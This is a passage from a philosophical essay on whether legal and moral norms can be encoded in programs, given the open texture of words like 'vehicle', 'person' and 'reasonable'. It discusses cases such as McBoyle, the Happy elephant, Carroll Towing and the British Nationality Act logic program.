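The experiments count against Fuller's claim that nobody can apply a rule without considering its purpose, at least as a description of what people do, since most participants counted a pair of harmless new shoes as a violation. They do not quite refute it, because the researchers had told participants what each rule was for. Participants may have needed that information to understand the words, even if they then followed the words against the purpose. Fuller was also making a claim about how judges ought to read statutes, which no survey could disprove.

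The even split over canoes can also be explained in more than one way. Tobia takes it, at face value, to suggest that there is no clear fact about whether the ordinary meaning of "vehicle" includes them. But half the participants might have one settled concept and half another, or each might have guessed, and forced yes-or-no answers don't distinguish between these possibilities. The survey was also limited to objects the researcher could name, so it couldn't test the kind of case that interested Waismann, an object that has not occurred to anyone.

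How much a majority's answer matters in court depends on a theory of interpretation. *Textualists* hold that judges should follow the ordinary meaning of a statute's words, so on their view it is fair to check judges' readings against the public's. *Testing Textualism's "Ordinary Meaning"* (2022) describes a growing body of surveys that do this. But *Ordinary Meaning and Ordinary People* argues from its own results for a presumption that words in statutes have a legal meaning. If that is right, a survey that asks how people use a word in everyday life could be accurate and still lead a judge to misread a statute.

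Most researchers in this field do not think that law should just copy lay opinion. The encyclopedia cites Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde, who argue that the ordinary notion of intention reflects a bias that the law should try to remove. A council has better reasons to care how visitors interpret its sign, because they have to obey it without a lawyer. If 90% of them regard a golf cart as a vehicle, the council can expect most people to leave theirs at the gate, but it still has to decide whether to let in a visitor who needs one because they cannot walk far.

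## Why "vehicle", "person" and "reasonable" resist definition

A council can survey visitors to find out whether they consider a golf cart a vehicle. It is much less clear what a majority's answer would settle about whether an elephant is a person, or whether ten weeks is a reasonable time to wait for a trial. All three words make cases hard to classify, but for different reasons, so a solution that works for one may fail for another.

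### Games, birds and vehicles

Plato's Socrates explained a word by looking for something common to everything it covers, and most philosophers have followed him. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that many words have no such common feature. His main example was "game", and Ben-Yami (2015), in *Vagueness and Family Resemblance*, goes through the obvious candidates for what all games share. Solitaire involves no competition. Wars have winners and losers but are not games. Some games, such as those teachers use in class, have a purpose outside themselves. Wittgenstein concluded that games are connected like members of a family, some of whom share a nose and others a way of walking. He called this *family resemblance* and compared it to a thread whose strength comes from many overlapping fibres, even if none runs its whole length.

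Vehicles seem to resemble one another in different ways. A car has wheels like a bicycle and an engine like a motorboat, and a motorboat floats like a canoe. All four carry people, but horses, lifts and stretchers do too, so that feature doesn't separate vehicles from everything else.

Likenesses alone would bring too many things under one word, though. The philosopher Julius Kovesi raised this objection in *Moral Notions* (2004, first published in 1967). Football resembles tennis because both use a ball, and tennis resembles chess because both have two players. By the same reasoning, sieges would be games because armies used to bombard cities with cannonballs, and duels would be games because they take two people. Ben-Yami answers a similar objection by pointing out that people introduce contrasting words together, such as "game" and "war", and each limits the other. Similarly, a horse resembles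 a vehicle in several respects, but "animal" already covers it.

In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people treat some members of a category as better examples than others. Her American participants considered a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, and a car a better example of a vehicle than a skateboard. According to *prototype theory*, which grew out of this work, people classify a thing by how closely it resembles the clearest examples rather than by checking it against a list of conditions. The clearest examples can change, since nobody in 1875 would have thought of a car as a typical vehicle. A poor example can still clearly belong to its category. Everyone who knows about birds agrees that a penguin is one, whereas skis may not be vehicles at all.

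A programmer could try to encode "vehicle" with points. A thing could get 3 points for having a motor, 3 for carrying a person, 2 for wheels and 2 for travelling on land, and count as a vehicle if it scores at least 8. A car scores 10, an aeroplane 8 and a bicycle 7, so only the bicycle fails. If a motor is worth 2 points and travelling on land is worth 3, the bicycle counts as a vehicle and the aeroplane does not. Neither set of weights is correct for vehicles in general. A council that wants to reduce noise has a reason to give motors more weight, but one that wants to protect its lawns does not.

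### The stolen aeroplane

American judges had to decide whether an aeroplane was a "vehicle" after William McBoyle, who ran an airport in Illinois, persuaded a pilot to steal one in 1926. The pilot flew it to Oklahoma. McBoyle was sentenced to three years in prison under the National Motor Vehicle Theft Act of 1919, which covered cars, trucks, motorcycles and "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails".

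In *McBoyle v. United States*, a federal appeal court upheld the conviction. Judge Phillips (1930) cited a dictionary that defined a vehicle as any means of transport and traced the word to a Latin one that could also mean a ship. He argued that an aeroplane serves the same general purpose as a car, because it propels itself, carries passengers and freight, and runs along the ground for part of each journey. He added that Congress had already named every known kind of self-propelled land vehicle, so the phrase at the end of the list had to cover something more, and on his reading it covered motorboats too.

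The Supreme Court reversed the decision in 1931. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes accepted that "vehicle" could mean something that travels by water or air, but he wrote that in everyday speech it "calls up the picture of a thing moving on land". Aeroplanes were well known in 1919, yet nobody mentioned them in the congressional reports or debates. He also argued that a criminal statute should give fair warning in language that ordinary people understand. In his view, courts should not extend the statute to aircraft merely because the same policy seems to apply, or because Congress would probably have chosen broader words if it had thought of aircraft.

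The judges agreed on the aeroplane's properties, but Phillips compared its function with a car's, while Holmes compared it with the picture that the word "vehicle" brings to mind. Holmes's argument from that picture is weak on its own. Most people don't picture a penguin when they hear "bird", though it is one, and most participants in Tobia's survey said that an aeroplane is a vehicle. His argument about fair warning is stronger, because it would hold even if "vehicle" could cover aeroplanes. It requires only that people who read this list of cars, trucks and motorcycles would not expect it to include aeroplanes.

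Congress added aircraft to the statute in 1945. Legislatures can often fill gaps in "vehicle" this way. Drafters may not foresee a new kind of machine, but once it exists they can name it and say whether the rule covers it, and they seldom have to settle much else.

### Who counts as a person

In law, calling something a person means giving it a status, roughly the ability to hold rights and owe duties. People who dispute the word are usually disputing who should have that status, and nobody decides whether a company is a person by comparing it with a typical person.

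The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross explained how words of this kind work in *Tû-Tû* (1957), using the example of ownership. Several facts can make someone an owner, such as buying a thing or inheriting it, and several consequences follow, such as a right to sell it. With five such facts and four consequences, lawyers would need twenty rules to connect each fact directly to each consequence. If they put the word "owner" in the middle, they need only nine. A simple encoding of "person" has the same shape:

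1. If x is a human being who was born alive, then Person(x).
2. If x is a registered company, then Person(x).
3. If Person(x), then x can own property.
4. If Person(x), then x can sue.
5. If Person(x) and someone detains x unlawfully, then x can ask a court for release.

A programmer who added "if x is an elephant, then Person(x)" would give elephants all three rights. Disputes about who counts as a person are therefore much more serious than disputes about whether an aeroplane is a vehicle. One possible solution is to change who has a particular right without changing who counts as a person.

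In American law, a company can be a person for one purpose and lack the protection that people have for another. A general federal statute defines "person" to include corporations unless the context indicates otherwise. In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a family-owned chain of craft shops was a person whose exercise of religion was protected, partly because protecting the company would protect its owners. But in *FCC v. AT&T* (2011), it held that a telephone company had no "personal privacy" under the law on access to government records, even though that law's definition of "person" included corporations.

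People who agree on the biology of embryos can still disagree about whether embryos are persons. In *Davis v. Davis* (1992), a divorcing couple in Tennessee disagreed about what should happen to their seven frozen embryos. The trial judge had treated the embryos as children and given the wife custody. The state's supreme court held that they were in an intermediate category, neither persons nor property, and deserved special respect because of their potential for human life. It then weighed both adults' interests and decided for the husband, who did not want to become a parent.

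In 2024 the Alabama Supreme Court held that an 1872 statute on the wrongful death of a "minor child" covered embryos outside the womb. The parents had sued after a hospital patient wandered into a fertility clinic's storage area and dropped several frozen embryos. After the ruling, clinics stopped treating patients for fear of lawsuits. Within weeks the legislature gave them immunity without deciding whether an embryo is a child, so the court's classification stood.

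The cases about elephants concern *habeas corpus*, a procedure for asking a court to end an unlawful detention. In *Nonhuman Rights Project v. Breheny* (2022), an animal-rights organisation asked New York's highest court to apply it to Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo. The court refused by five votes to two. The majority accepted that elephants are intelligent and deserve proper care, but held that the procedure protects the liberty of human beings. It also linked legal personhood to the capacity to bear duties, and warned that a decision for Happy could disrupt property rights, farming and medical research. This last worry makes sense if "person" works as Ross's model suggests, because adding one way to qualify as a person could then have many legal consequences.

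The argument from duties would also exclude infants and adults in a coma, who can't bear duties either, but nobody doubts that a court could order their release. Eugene Fahey, one of the court's own judges, had pointed this out in an earlier case about chimpanzees. Judge Rowan Wilson, dissenting in Happy's case, noted that enslaved people, married women and children had all used the procedure at times when the law denied them many other rights. Wilson inferred that a court could release Happy without first deciding that she was a person for every purpose. In the encoding above, that would mean adding elephants only to line 5.

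In January 2025, the Colorado Supreme Court ruled unanimously against five elephants at a Colorado Springs zoo. It held that the state's habeas corpus statute applies only to persons, and that an elephant is not a person, however sophisticated its mind or social life. On this view, better evidence about elephants could not have changed the result, whereas a mechanic's evidence about a strange machine might help show whether it is a vehicle.

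Defining "person" as "human being" fits how most people use the word, and it makes the elephants an easy case for a judge who follows ordinary usage. But the definition doesn't explain why companies are persons, and it is little help with embryos, since both sides can agree that a human embryo is biologically human.

Legislatures have also settled the status of some things in advance. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed statutes that deny legal personhood to artificial intelligence and nonhuman animals. A federal appeals court ruled in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) that an AI system cannot be an inventor under American patent law, because the statute requires an "individual", which the court took to mean a human being. Neither the statutes nor the ruling depended on what any particular system could do.

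### What a reasonable precaution costs

A legislator who requires "reasonable" care has usually chosen to let whoever applies the rule judge what conduct it demands. Hart thought this judgement meant balancing the harm a precaution prevents against what people have to give up for it. The American judge Learned Hand expressed a similar balance in algebra in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947).

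In January 1944, a tug's crew adjusted the ropes that held a line of barges in New York harbour. One barge, which was carrying flour, drifted away and struck a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in its hull. The barge's attendant, or *bargee*, had been ashore since the previous afternoon. If he had been on board, he could have reported the leak, and nearby tugs could have pumped out the water. Instead, the barge sank. To decide whether its owner was partly at fault, Hand compared three quantities:

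- B, the burden of taking a precaution;
- P, the probability that harm will occur without it;
- L, the size of the loss if the harm occurs.

The owner owes the precaution if B < P × L.

Suppose that a bargee costs $40 a day (B), that the chance of a serious accident on a day without a bargee is 1 in 1,000 (P), and that an accident would cost $100,000 (L). Then P × L is $100, which is more than $40, so leaving the barge unattended is unreasonable. If the chance is 1 in 5,000, P × L is only $20, and the owner may leave the barge unattended. The answer changes when P equals B/L, which here is 1 in 2,500.

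The formula replaces "reasonable" with a calculation that any program can do, but somebody has to supply the numbers, and each requires a judgement like the original one. Accidents are more likely on a short January day in a crowded wartime harbour than on an average day, so P depends on which days we count. L depends on whether we include only the barge and its flour, or also the chance that someone drowns. B includes the bargee's loss of freedom as well as wages, since Hand accepted that a barge "must not be the bargee's prison".

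A bargee can't prevent every accident, either, so the right comparison is between B and the loss that the precaution would avoid. If a bargee would prevent half the accidents in the first example, he would save $50 a day and the owner should pay for one. If he would prevent only a third, he would save about $33 and the owner doesn't need to. Two experts could easily disagree about that fraction even if they agree about the price of flour.

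Hand did not put any numbers into the formula himself. He concluded that it was fair to expect a bargee on board during the working hours of daylight, unless he had an excuse for being away. Two years later, in *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949), he wrote that of the three quantities only the burden could ever be estimated in numbers, and often not even that. The formula is still useful because it shows what the parties have to argue about. Someone who thinks the owner was careless must say which of the three quantities the owner misjudged.

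Most people probably don't calculate like this when they call something reasonable. One view is that they ask what people usually do, and another is that they ask what people ought to do. *How People Judge What Is Reasonable* (Tobia, 2018) tested these views by asking participants for the average, ideal or reasonable amount of various things. For the delay before a criminal trial, participants put the average at 17 weeks and the ideal at 7, and the mean answer for a reasonable delay was 10. The reasonable amount also fell between the average and the ideal for other questions, including lawyers' fees and the interest on a loan. Tobia concluded that people's idea of the reasonable combines what is common with what is good.

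Hand had already rejected the view that common practice settles the matter. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), he held the owners of two tugs liable for not having working radios that could have warned the crews of a storm, even though most tug owners did not provide them. He thought a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a precaution. An ideal standard would be too strict, since almost everybody would count as careless under it.

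Tobia's results fit this middle position, but a mean of 10 weeks does not prove that each participant used a mixed standard, because some could have answered with the average and others with the ideal. A programmer also cannot use the results as a formula. A survey of court records could supply the average, but the ideal is another value judgement, and so is the decision about where the reasonable amount should fall between the two.

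### Lies, promises and harm

Moral words often cover acts that do not look alike. Kovesi describes a man who knocks over a teapot while reaching for the salt and, on another day, destroys a sandcastle when he jumps back from a wave. He did both inadvertently. Someone who wanted a third example would not search for an act that looked like these two.

Kovesi used two terms from Aristotle to explain what connects them. The *material elements* of a thing are whatever can vary without making it something else. A table, for example, may be round or square and have three or four legs. The *formal element* is the reason for grouping the instances together. We group tables together because people need flat surfaces at a convenient height when they sit down to eat or write. The material elements of murder include stabbing, poisoning and pushing someone off a cliff. Its formal element, according to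 Kovesi, is that someone intentionally takes an innocent person's life for personal gain or satisfaction. A killing that fits this description is murder even if nobody has used the method before.

Kovesi argues that the instances of a moral term belong together because people have a reason to treat them alike, such as a need to blame or excuse, even when no list of features unites them. Somebody who doesn't understand that reason can't tell what else the term covers. His example is dirt. Custard is dirt when it is spilled down a waistcoat but not when it is still on the plate, and sand is dirt on a camera lens but not on the beach. However long we studied custard, we would not learn the difference. AAPAE's *Julius Kovesi on concepts and moral philosophy*, a short article from an Australian association for applied ethics, makes the same point about digital books, which have little in common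 with paper ones but are still books.

Kovesi said that the conditions for using such words have open texture. He meant something a little different from Waismann, whose examples were cases that neither usage nor the facts settle. For Kovesi, even "table" has open texture, because people can always find new ways to make something that is unmistakably a table.

Kovesi described lying as saying what is not the case with the intention to deceive, and tested this description on a well-known example. A maniac comes to the door looking for his victim, who is hiding inside, and the householder says that the victim has just disappeared around the corner. Philosophers often present this as a conflict between the principles that lying is wrong and that people should save lives. Kovesi imagined a language with a word, "savingdeceit", for saving a life by deceiving someone. The word would also cover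 disguising the victim as an old woman or pushing a wardrobe in front of his door. In that language the householder has not lied, so the rule against lying needs no exception.

English already has a similar arrangement for promises. If a man tells you he will hit you on the head, nobody thinks he is obliged to do it. Because we call this a threat, we can say that people ought to keep their promises without adding "except promises to hit someone". If English had no word for threats, the rule would need that exception and many others.

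Kovesi calls a moral notion *complete* if people have formed it entirely from a moral point of view, as with "murder". "Killing" is incomplete, because some killings are wrong and others are not. He argued that a principle containing a complete notion, such as "murder is wrong", cannot serve as the first premise of a useful deduction, because by the time we know that an act was murder, we have already judged it. That seems right when the same person classifies the act and applies the principle. A program that receives Murder(x) from somebody else can still apply the rule, but that person has already made the moral judgement.

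"Harm" causes a further difficulty because people use it to mean both setting back someone's interests and wronging them, two senses the philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished in *Harm to Others* (1984). A rule against all setbacks would forbid far too much, including opening a better bakery across the street from an existing one. If the rule covered only wrongful setbacks, it would forbid roughly the right things, but nobody could apply it without already knowing which setbacks are wrongful. A programmer could stipulate either meaning but would still face the problem that comes with it.

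Tapper and Mooney, in the *Introduction* to a collection of essays about Kovesi, call the formal element the most difficult point in his thought. They note the truism that the formal element of "table" is whatever a thing must have to count as a table. Kovesi's account of murder illustrates the difficulty. A son who kills his dying mother at her request, to end her pain, takes an innocent life intentionally but gains nothing. Kovesi's wording seems not to count him as a murderer, although English law would. Kovesi admitted that nobody can state a formal element precisely once and for all. But if people understand the reason for a word only roughly, they may disagree about which new cases it covers.

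J. M. Brennan took up Kovesi's approach in *The Open-Texture of Moral Concepts* (1977) and argued that such disagreements do have answers. According to *The Open Texture of Moral Concepts*, A. S. C.'s 1978 review of the book, Brennan held that anyone who makes a moral judgement implicitly claims that every reflective person ought to agree. He thought people could in principle settle moral disagreements, but only by proposing and testing hypotheses, much as scientists do, and not by deducing the answer from the criteria for using a moral word. Someone might propose, for example, that lying is wrong because it damages trust, and then see whether this explains our judgements about the householder and the maniac.

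The comparison with science is helpful up to a point. A meteorologist who says that a certain cloud always brings hail is wrong if the cloud appears and no hail falls, whatever anyone wants. In Kovesi's example, a moral notion develops only if people with different interests accept it. Bus conductors sometimes print the wrong ticket and sell it to a later passenger, which looks suspicious to an inspector. They start calling this a "misticket" and hope the word will serve as an excuse. Their proposal fails if the inspectors reject it, and Kovesi says the inspectors' interests take the place of the scientist's counterexamples. If the two groups never agree, there is no such notion as a misticket, although conductors still print the wrong tickets. Similarly, people who disagree about whether destroying an embryo is murder all use the same word, but they may never have reached the agreement that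 would make it cover this case.

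## Does open texture show that norms cannot be encoded?

A program that applies a rule against murder has to do something when it receives a case about an embryo, even if the people who use the word "murder" have never agreed on an answer. It can return a verdict that nobody has settled, or it can return none. A general argument against encoding norms starts from this choice:

1. A norm's terms leave some possible cases undetermined.
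2. A complete encoding returns a verdict in every possible case.
3. So in the undetermined cases, a complete encoding's verdict comes from whoever wrote the encoding, not from the norm.
4. An encoding that returns no verdict in those cases is incomplete.
5. So no encoding of the norm both decides every case and adds nothing to the norm.

Using a simplified version of Hart's view, Gordon (1990), in *An Abductive Theory of Legal Issues*, defines exactly when rules decide a case. Let R be the rules, F the facts and V the claim that somebody has broken a rule. The rules decide the case if R and F together entail V or entail ¬V. The park rule alone doesn't decide the case of the child's scooter, and any definition that did would add something the council never wrote.

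The argument requires only one possible undetermined case, so its conclusion could be true even of an encoding that gives the right answer for everything anyone ever brings into the park. The argument also doesn't apply to every norm. For example, a rule that admits forty listed cars to a private car park may leave nothing open that matters.

Whether a complete encoding is possible depends largely on the requirement that it "adds nothing" to the norm. A weaker standard would require only that the encoding never contradict the norm. If the park rule really leaves the scooter open, then a program that bans it and a program that admits it both meet this standard, and a complete encoding is possible. But the council's rule would not fully justify either program's verdict.

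A cautious programmer could add a third answer, "undetermined", and send those cases to a person. Under step 4, this encoding is incomplete, though it may be the most honest one available. The program must still separate clear cases from unclear ones, and "clear case" is itself vague, as Endicott pointed out, so the program may draw a sharp line where the norm has none.

An encoding may also be unable to describe a case. Gordon concludes that no bounded set of symbols could serve every future interpretation, because words in a natural language acquire new shades of meaning and a logical language needs a separate symbol for each meaning. For example, a nationality program written before in vitro fertilisation might have had a single predicate, Mother(x, y). A clerk could enter the surrogate or the egg donor, but could not record that the two women had different grounds for being called the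 mother.

### Where definitions stop

Defining a term more carefully introduces other terms that may need defining. A definition of "vehicle" might use "self-propelled", which needs a definition too. This regress can continue forever, go round in a circle, or stop at terms that somebody or something applies without a further definition. The program works only if the regress stops. Franklin compares the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. At some point the word "cat" has to connect to people's experience of cats.

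Definitions are still useful despite the regress, because each one may leave fewer doubtful cases than the last. For example, "weighs more than three tonnes" has fewer doubtful cases than "heavy". Ronald Dworkin, one of Hart's main critics, suggested that rules of interpretation could eliminate open texture from the law. In *Eliminability of "Open Texture" of Law*, Kasatkin (2019) defends Hart's view that these rules only reduce it.

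Measurements are often a good place to stop defining terms. If the speed limit is 50 kilometres an hour and an approved camera records 57, a program only has to compare two numbers. Some doubts remain, such as the distance over which to average the speed, but a legislature can settle most of them by specifying the camera and the procedure.

A numerical speed limit works well because speed is closely related to danger and drivers need to know the limit beforehand. It could not replace the whole duty to drive carefully. A driver who passes a school in thick fog at 48 kilometres an hour may be driving very dangerously. The legislature could add numbers for visibility and the distance to the next car, but a general duty of care is meant to cover kinds of bad driving that nobody has listed.

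Franklin gives an example in which the obvious measurement is the wrong one. English law traditionally divides animals into domestic ones, whose owners are liable for the damage they do, and wild ones. Sheep are easy to classify, and so are wild lions. But bees are wild until somebody hives them. They then become that person's property in a limited sense, until they swarm and are wild again. A tame seagull in a photographer's studio is not a domestic animal, and neither is a performing bear. A biologist could supply a list of species and a reliable test for each, and the program would then have a definite answer for every bee. That answer would be useless, because the legal distinction depends on which animals people can sensibly own, and a bee doesn't change species when it leaves the hive.

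*Fuzzy logic* replaces true and false with degrees, so a program might record that a car is a vehicle to degree 1, a motorcycle to degree 0.5 and roller skates to degree 0.1. Franklin doubts that this helps much. Researchers have no recognised method for getting these numbers from speakers, and the reason for a rule may matter more than the number. If the council bans vehicles because they injure people, it matters that roller skates seldom injure anyone. A program that has to admit or refuse a visitor also needs a cut-off, and the park rule doesn't specify one.

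### Deciding what a word will mean

A legislature can stipulate a definition. Suppose the council enacts that a "vehicle" is anything with a motor of more than 250 watts. If the scooter's motor exceeds that, the ban on it now comes from the norm, because the council had the authority to change its own rule. The argument then no longer applies to scooters, and it applies elsewhere only if the new definition leaves some other case open.

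The main objection to stipulation is that it can give bad results. This definition lets in a four-horse coach but keeps out a powerful electric wheelchair and the gardener's mower. The council can add exceptions, but, as Hart warned, it is still deciding cases it has not yet seen.

A precise rule is sometimes better than a vague one, even though it gets some cases wrong. A voting age of 18 excludes some thoughtful seventeen-year-olds and includes some nineteen-year-olds who have never thought about politics. Most people would still prefer it to a rule that gives the vote to anyone "sufficiently mature", because officials would then have to judge each voter and could exclude people they dislike.

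Programmers usually lack the council's authority. If a contractor writes the 250-watt limit into the software that controls the park gate, the bylaw stays the same. A visitor whose scooter the gate keeps out can fairly complain that nobody entitled to ban it has done so, even if the council would have chosen the same limit.

### Susskind's defence of limited systems

None of this matters much if undetermined cases are rare. Richard Susskind, a Scottish lawyer, relied on this point in a 1987 book about *expert systems*, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge to a problem. According to Ennals in *Book Reviews*, the book concludes that legal philosophy presents no theoretical obstacle to rule-based systems "of limited scope". Susskind accepted that legal rules have open texture, but argued that they also have a core where lawyers could use a deductive program, and that lawyers could rely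 on their own judgement outside it.

Susskind later set out the limits of legal expert systems in *Artificial Intelligence, Expert Systems and Law*. They should be used by lawyers or others who know some law, and should assist legal experts rather than replace them. They should also be expected to reason only from legal rules, since the systems of 1990 could not reason from principles or purposes.

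A program restricted to easy cases can still tell lawyers things they don't know, because a case that is easy for a specialist can be "hopelessly difficult for non-experts", as Susskind puts it in *Artificial intelligence and legal reasoning*. Susskind and Phillip Capper built a program for the English law on latent damage, which covers defects that stay hidden for years. The statute fills about six dense pages, and a general solicitor might struggle to work out from them when a client's time to sue runs out, even if every specialist would give the same date.

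The strongest opposition came from Philip Leith, who held that there are no clear cases and gave examples of apparently clear ones that courts had decided in unexpected ways. In *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System*, Leith (2010) looks back on these systems as a failure and blames that failure partly on Hart's idea of an agreed core. One of the barristers he and a colleague had interviewed told them that very few cases would come out the same way whoever the judge was.

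That is good evidence about a barrister's work, but, as Llewellyn recognised, litigated cases are not typical. Leith also blames the failure on designers who didn't find out what lawyers needed and on funders who ignored criticism. Those problems could leave a program unused even if its rules had no open texture.

Leith's point about change is harder to answer. Courts sometimes alter a rule instead of adding to it, and Gordon agrees that the simple picture of a growing core leaves this out. A case that was easy when the programmer encoded the rule may be hard a year later, but the program will still return its old answer.

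Bench-Capon and Visser are dissatisfied with the strategy of keeping to easy cases. Somebody first has to separate them from the hard ones, which involve much of what is distinctive about legal reasoning. Susskind's answer was to leave the sorting to a trained user, which is reasonable in a solicitor's office. But a member of the public using the same program may not notice that a case is doubtful, and will get an answer that looks as certain as any other.

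### The same gaps in front of a judge

On Hart's account, judges also have to go beyond the rule in doubtful cases. The argument from open texture is therefore about norms, and is no reason to think that machines apply them worse than people do.

A judge still differs from an encoder. A judge decides after hearing about a particular child and a particular scooter, with authority from the legal system, and the losing side may be able to appeal. An encoder usually decides beforehand and for everyone, often without any authority and perhaps without noticing that they are making a decision.

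Lucy (2023), in *Algorithms and adjudication*, thinks that exercising judgement in hard cases is part of what a court does. On this view, using algorithms to decide such cases would replace adjudication rather than improve it, which Lucy calls "not a game-changing intervention, but a game-ending one". This seems right if the algorithm's supporters assume that every case already has a determinate answer for it to find. To show that the replacement would be worse, Lucy needs the further claim that algorithms could not achieve most of the benefits of ordinary adjudication. Litigants who have waited years for a hearing might weigh those benefits differently from legal philosophers.

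### How much the argument proves

People draw three different conclusions from open texture. The most modest is that no encoding is both complete and faithful. The argument supports this for any norm that leaves at least one possible case undetermined, if "faithful" means adding nothing to the norm.

Another conclusion is that encoding norms is often impractical. The argument doesn't provide the evidence this needs about how often doubtful cases arise and how hard they are to deal with. Franklin's review does support the conclusion, but open texture is only one of the nine obstacles it lists, which also include context, causation and the balancing of reasons. Even the instruction "If it's raining outside, carry an umbrella" depends on unstated assumptions that the listener is not a baby, is about to go out and can afford an umbrella. A legal rule depends on too many such assumptions for anyone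 to usefully write them all down.

Franklin also examines a Dutch dispute over a tent, which the computer scientist Henry Prakken had encoded. Van der Velde let a couple, the Nieborgs, use his large tent at a campsite, and they did some work on his house. Nieborg later claimed that the work had paid for the tent. Van der Velde took it back by force and sold it to someone else.

Prakken encoded the Dutch rules on possession, their exceptions, and the order in which each side answered the other. But the outcome of the case depended on whether van der Velde had sold or lent the tent to Nieborg. Nieborg argued that he had done too much work for it to be a thank-you for a loan. Three witnesses, including van der Velde, said Nieborg had expressed gratitude, and the judge decided it was a loan. Prakken's encoding listed this evidence but didn't measure how strongly it supported either side.

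The difficulty here was finding out what two men had agreed, not open texture, since everybody knew what a loan was. Franklin concluded in 2012 that formal methods could represent the structure of a legal argument but that AI could not judge its strength. Language models now make judgements of this sort, so the second claim is out of date. Better judgement would not affect the argument from open texture, though, because if the norm leaves a case undetermined, even an excellent verdict has to rest partly on something other than the norm.

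Open texture alone does not support the most extreme conclusion, that deductive systems are useless. That conclusion would also require undetermined cases to be so common, or so hard to notice, that nobody could rely on the systems' answers in other cases.

### When nobody has authority over the word

A council can settle what "vehicle" means in its own bylaw, but no court or legislature has that authority over "cruel" or "wrong" as moral terms. Suppose a programmer defines cruelty as causing physical pain for no benefit. A man tells a child, for fun, that her mother has died. He has been cruel, but the definition doesn't cover what he did. If a parliament wrote the definition into a statute, he might not be guilty under it, but what he did would be no less cruel.

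That definition gets a clear case wrong. Unclear moral cases raise a different problem. In *Moral Indeterminacy, Normative Powers and Convention*, Dougherty (2016) gives the example of a noisy party in a town with no custom about when parties should end. Making noise is fine at 8 p.m. and wrong at 3 a.m., but there is no exact moment when it becomes wrong. A party that is still loud at 11.30 p.m. may be a borderline case.

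Dougherty thinks we are right to be uneasy about the idea that any choice will do in such a case, because the choice affects other people and we want to be able to justify it to them. We often prefer tossing a coin to letting someone pick, and he suggests this is because everyone can see that a coin is unbiased, whereas a host who picks midnight may just be favouring the guests over the neighbours.

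*Moral realists* think that there are moral facts and that some moral judgements are true because they fit those facts. How a realist should respond to the argument depends on why moral terms have borderline cases. Dougherty's *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics* sets out several explanations.

Epistemicists can say that "wrong", like "tall", has an exact boundary that nobody can know. The argument's first premise would then be false for "wrong", at least in cases like the party. Critics reply that moral facts must be knowable to guide anyone. They also find it strange that so much could depend on a tiny difference. Some realists reach a similar view by comparing "wrong" to "gold". They hold that "wrong" refers to a real moral kind whose boundary doesn't depend on how people use the word.

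Alternatively, the moral facts themselves may be unsettled. In that case, the first premise would be true, and a perfectly precise language would be too precise to describe morality correctly. For example, a predicate Wrong(x) that is true or false of every act would misdescribe the party at 11.30.

A realist could also say, more in the spirit of Waismann, that speakers have never settled whether "wrong" applies to such cases. This makes moral questions depend on language in an odd way. If someone is agonising over whether an act is wrong, and a linguist finds that the community's usage does apply the word to it, that finding doesn't seem to settle what the person should do. It is also hard to see how two communities could really disagree about what is wrong if each was just using the word in its own way.

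On all of these views, a programmer cannot make an act permissible by choosing a definition. A *conventionalist* can offer more, because people sometimes change what they owe each other by agreeing on it. If all the residents agree that parties may be loud until midnight, they give up their complaints about noise before then and take on a duty to stop at midnight. Dougherty argues that they can do this without a meeting. Suppose Jones happens to end a party at midnight, Smith copies Jones, and others follow. If the neighbours merely put up with this, nothing has changed morally. But if they all come to accept midnight as the limit, and everybody knows that they do, the limit becomes morally binding. A programmer who encoded it would only be recording what the residents had already settled. If a software company chose midnight for them instead, the residents would keep their complaints, because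 the company can give up only its own.

This works only within the community that accepts the convention, and only if the convention is just. If an oppressed group has learned to accept rules that keep it down, the people who benefit from those rules still have their obligations. A minority that openly rejects the midnight limit also still has grounds for complaint, unless it accepts that the majority should decide such things. *Moral powers and the moral community* (Cruft, 2023) discusses the philosopher Henry Richardson's bolder view that where valid moral norms leave a practical question open, the moral community's further efforts can help to determine which actions are right.

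Dougherty's own account cannot go that far, because people can give up only their own claims. If a foetus is a borderline case of a person, the reason against ending its life doesn't come from the neighbours, so they can't remove it by agreement. They could bind themselves to a stricter rule, or promise not to punish women who have abortions in such cases, but neither would make it clearly permissible to end the foetus's life.

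## Complete, partial and defeasible definitions in legal programs

A programmer who has no authority to settle what "vehicle" means must still decide what a program will do when the answer is unsettled. The program's behavior depends on the form of its definitions, and programmers have tried several forms. These differ in how they handle two cases in the park, the six-year-old on a slow electric scooter and an ambulance that has come for an injured child.

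### A statute in 500 rules

In July and August 1983, Fariba Sadri, a student, translated about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into logic without expert legal help. The whole encoding had about 500 rules. In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) say they chose the Act partly because it was controversial, fairly self-contained and too new to have any case law. It also depended mostly on plain matters such as where and when someone was born.

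Each rule is a *Horn clause*, which has one conclusion and any number of conditions. In simplified form, one of the Act's first rules is:

> Citizen(x) if BornInUK(x) and BornSinceActBegan(x) and Parent(z, x) and CitizenWhenBorn(z, x).

The last condition means that z was a citizen when x was born. The program works backwards from a question. To find out whether Peter is a citizen, it looks for a rule with that conclusion and tries to establish each condition, using further rules where it can. When it reaches a term that no rule defines, it can prompt the user for the answer. In a sample session, the user reports that Peter was born in the UK on 3 May 1983 and that William is his father. After more questions about William, the program confirms that Peter was a citizen on 16 January 1984. It can also list the rules it used.

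Vague phrases such as "good character" and "sufficient knowledge of English" appear only at the lowest level, among the undefined terms. Sergot and colleagues assumed that these phrases apply and attached them to the answer as conditions, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character." This approach differs slightly from the question-and-answer design that Bench-Capon and Visser describe, but in both a person has to judge Peter's character.

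The park rule works the same way. If no rule defines Vehicle(x), the program prompts the user to say whether the scooter is a vehicle and accepts the answer. The programmer could reduce the user's work by adding three rules, under which x is a vehicle if it is a car, a bus or an ambulance. The user then answers "no" to each of the three questions about the scooter, and the program concludes that it is not a vehicle.

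### When failure to prove counts as "no"

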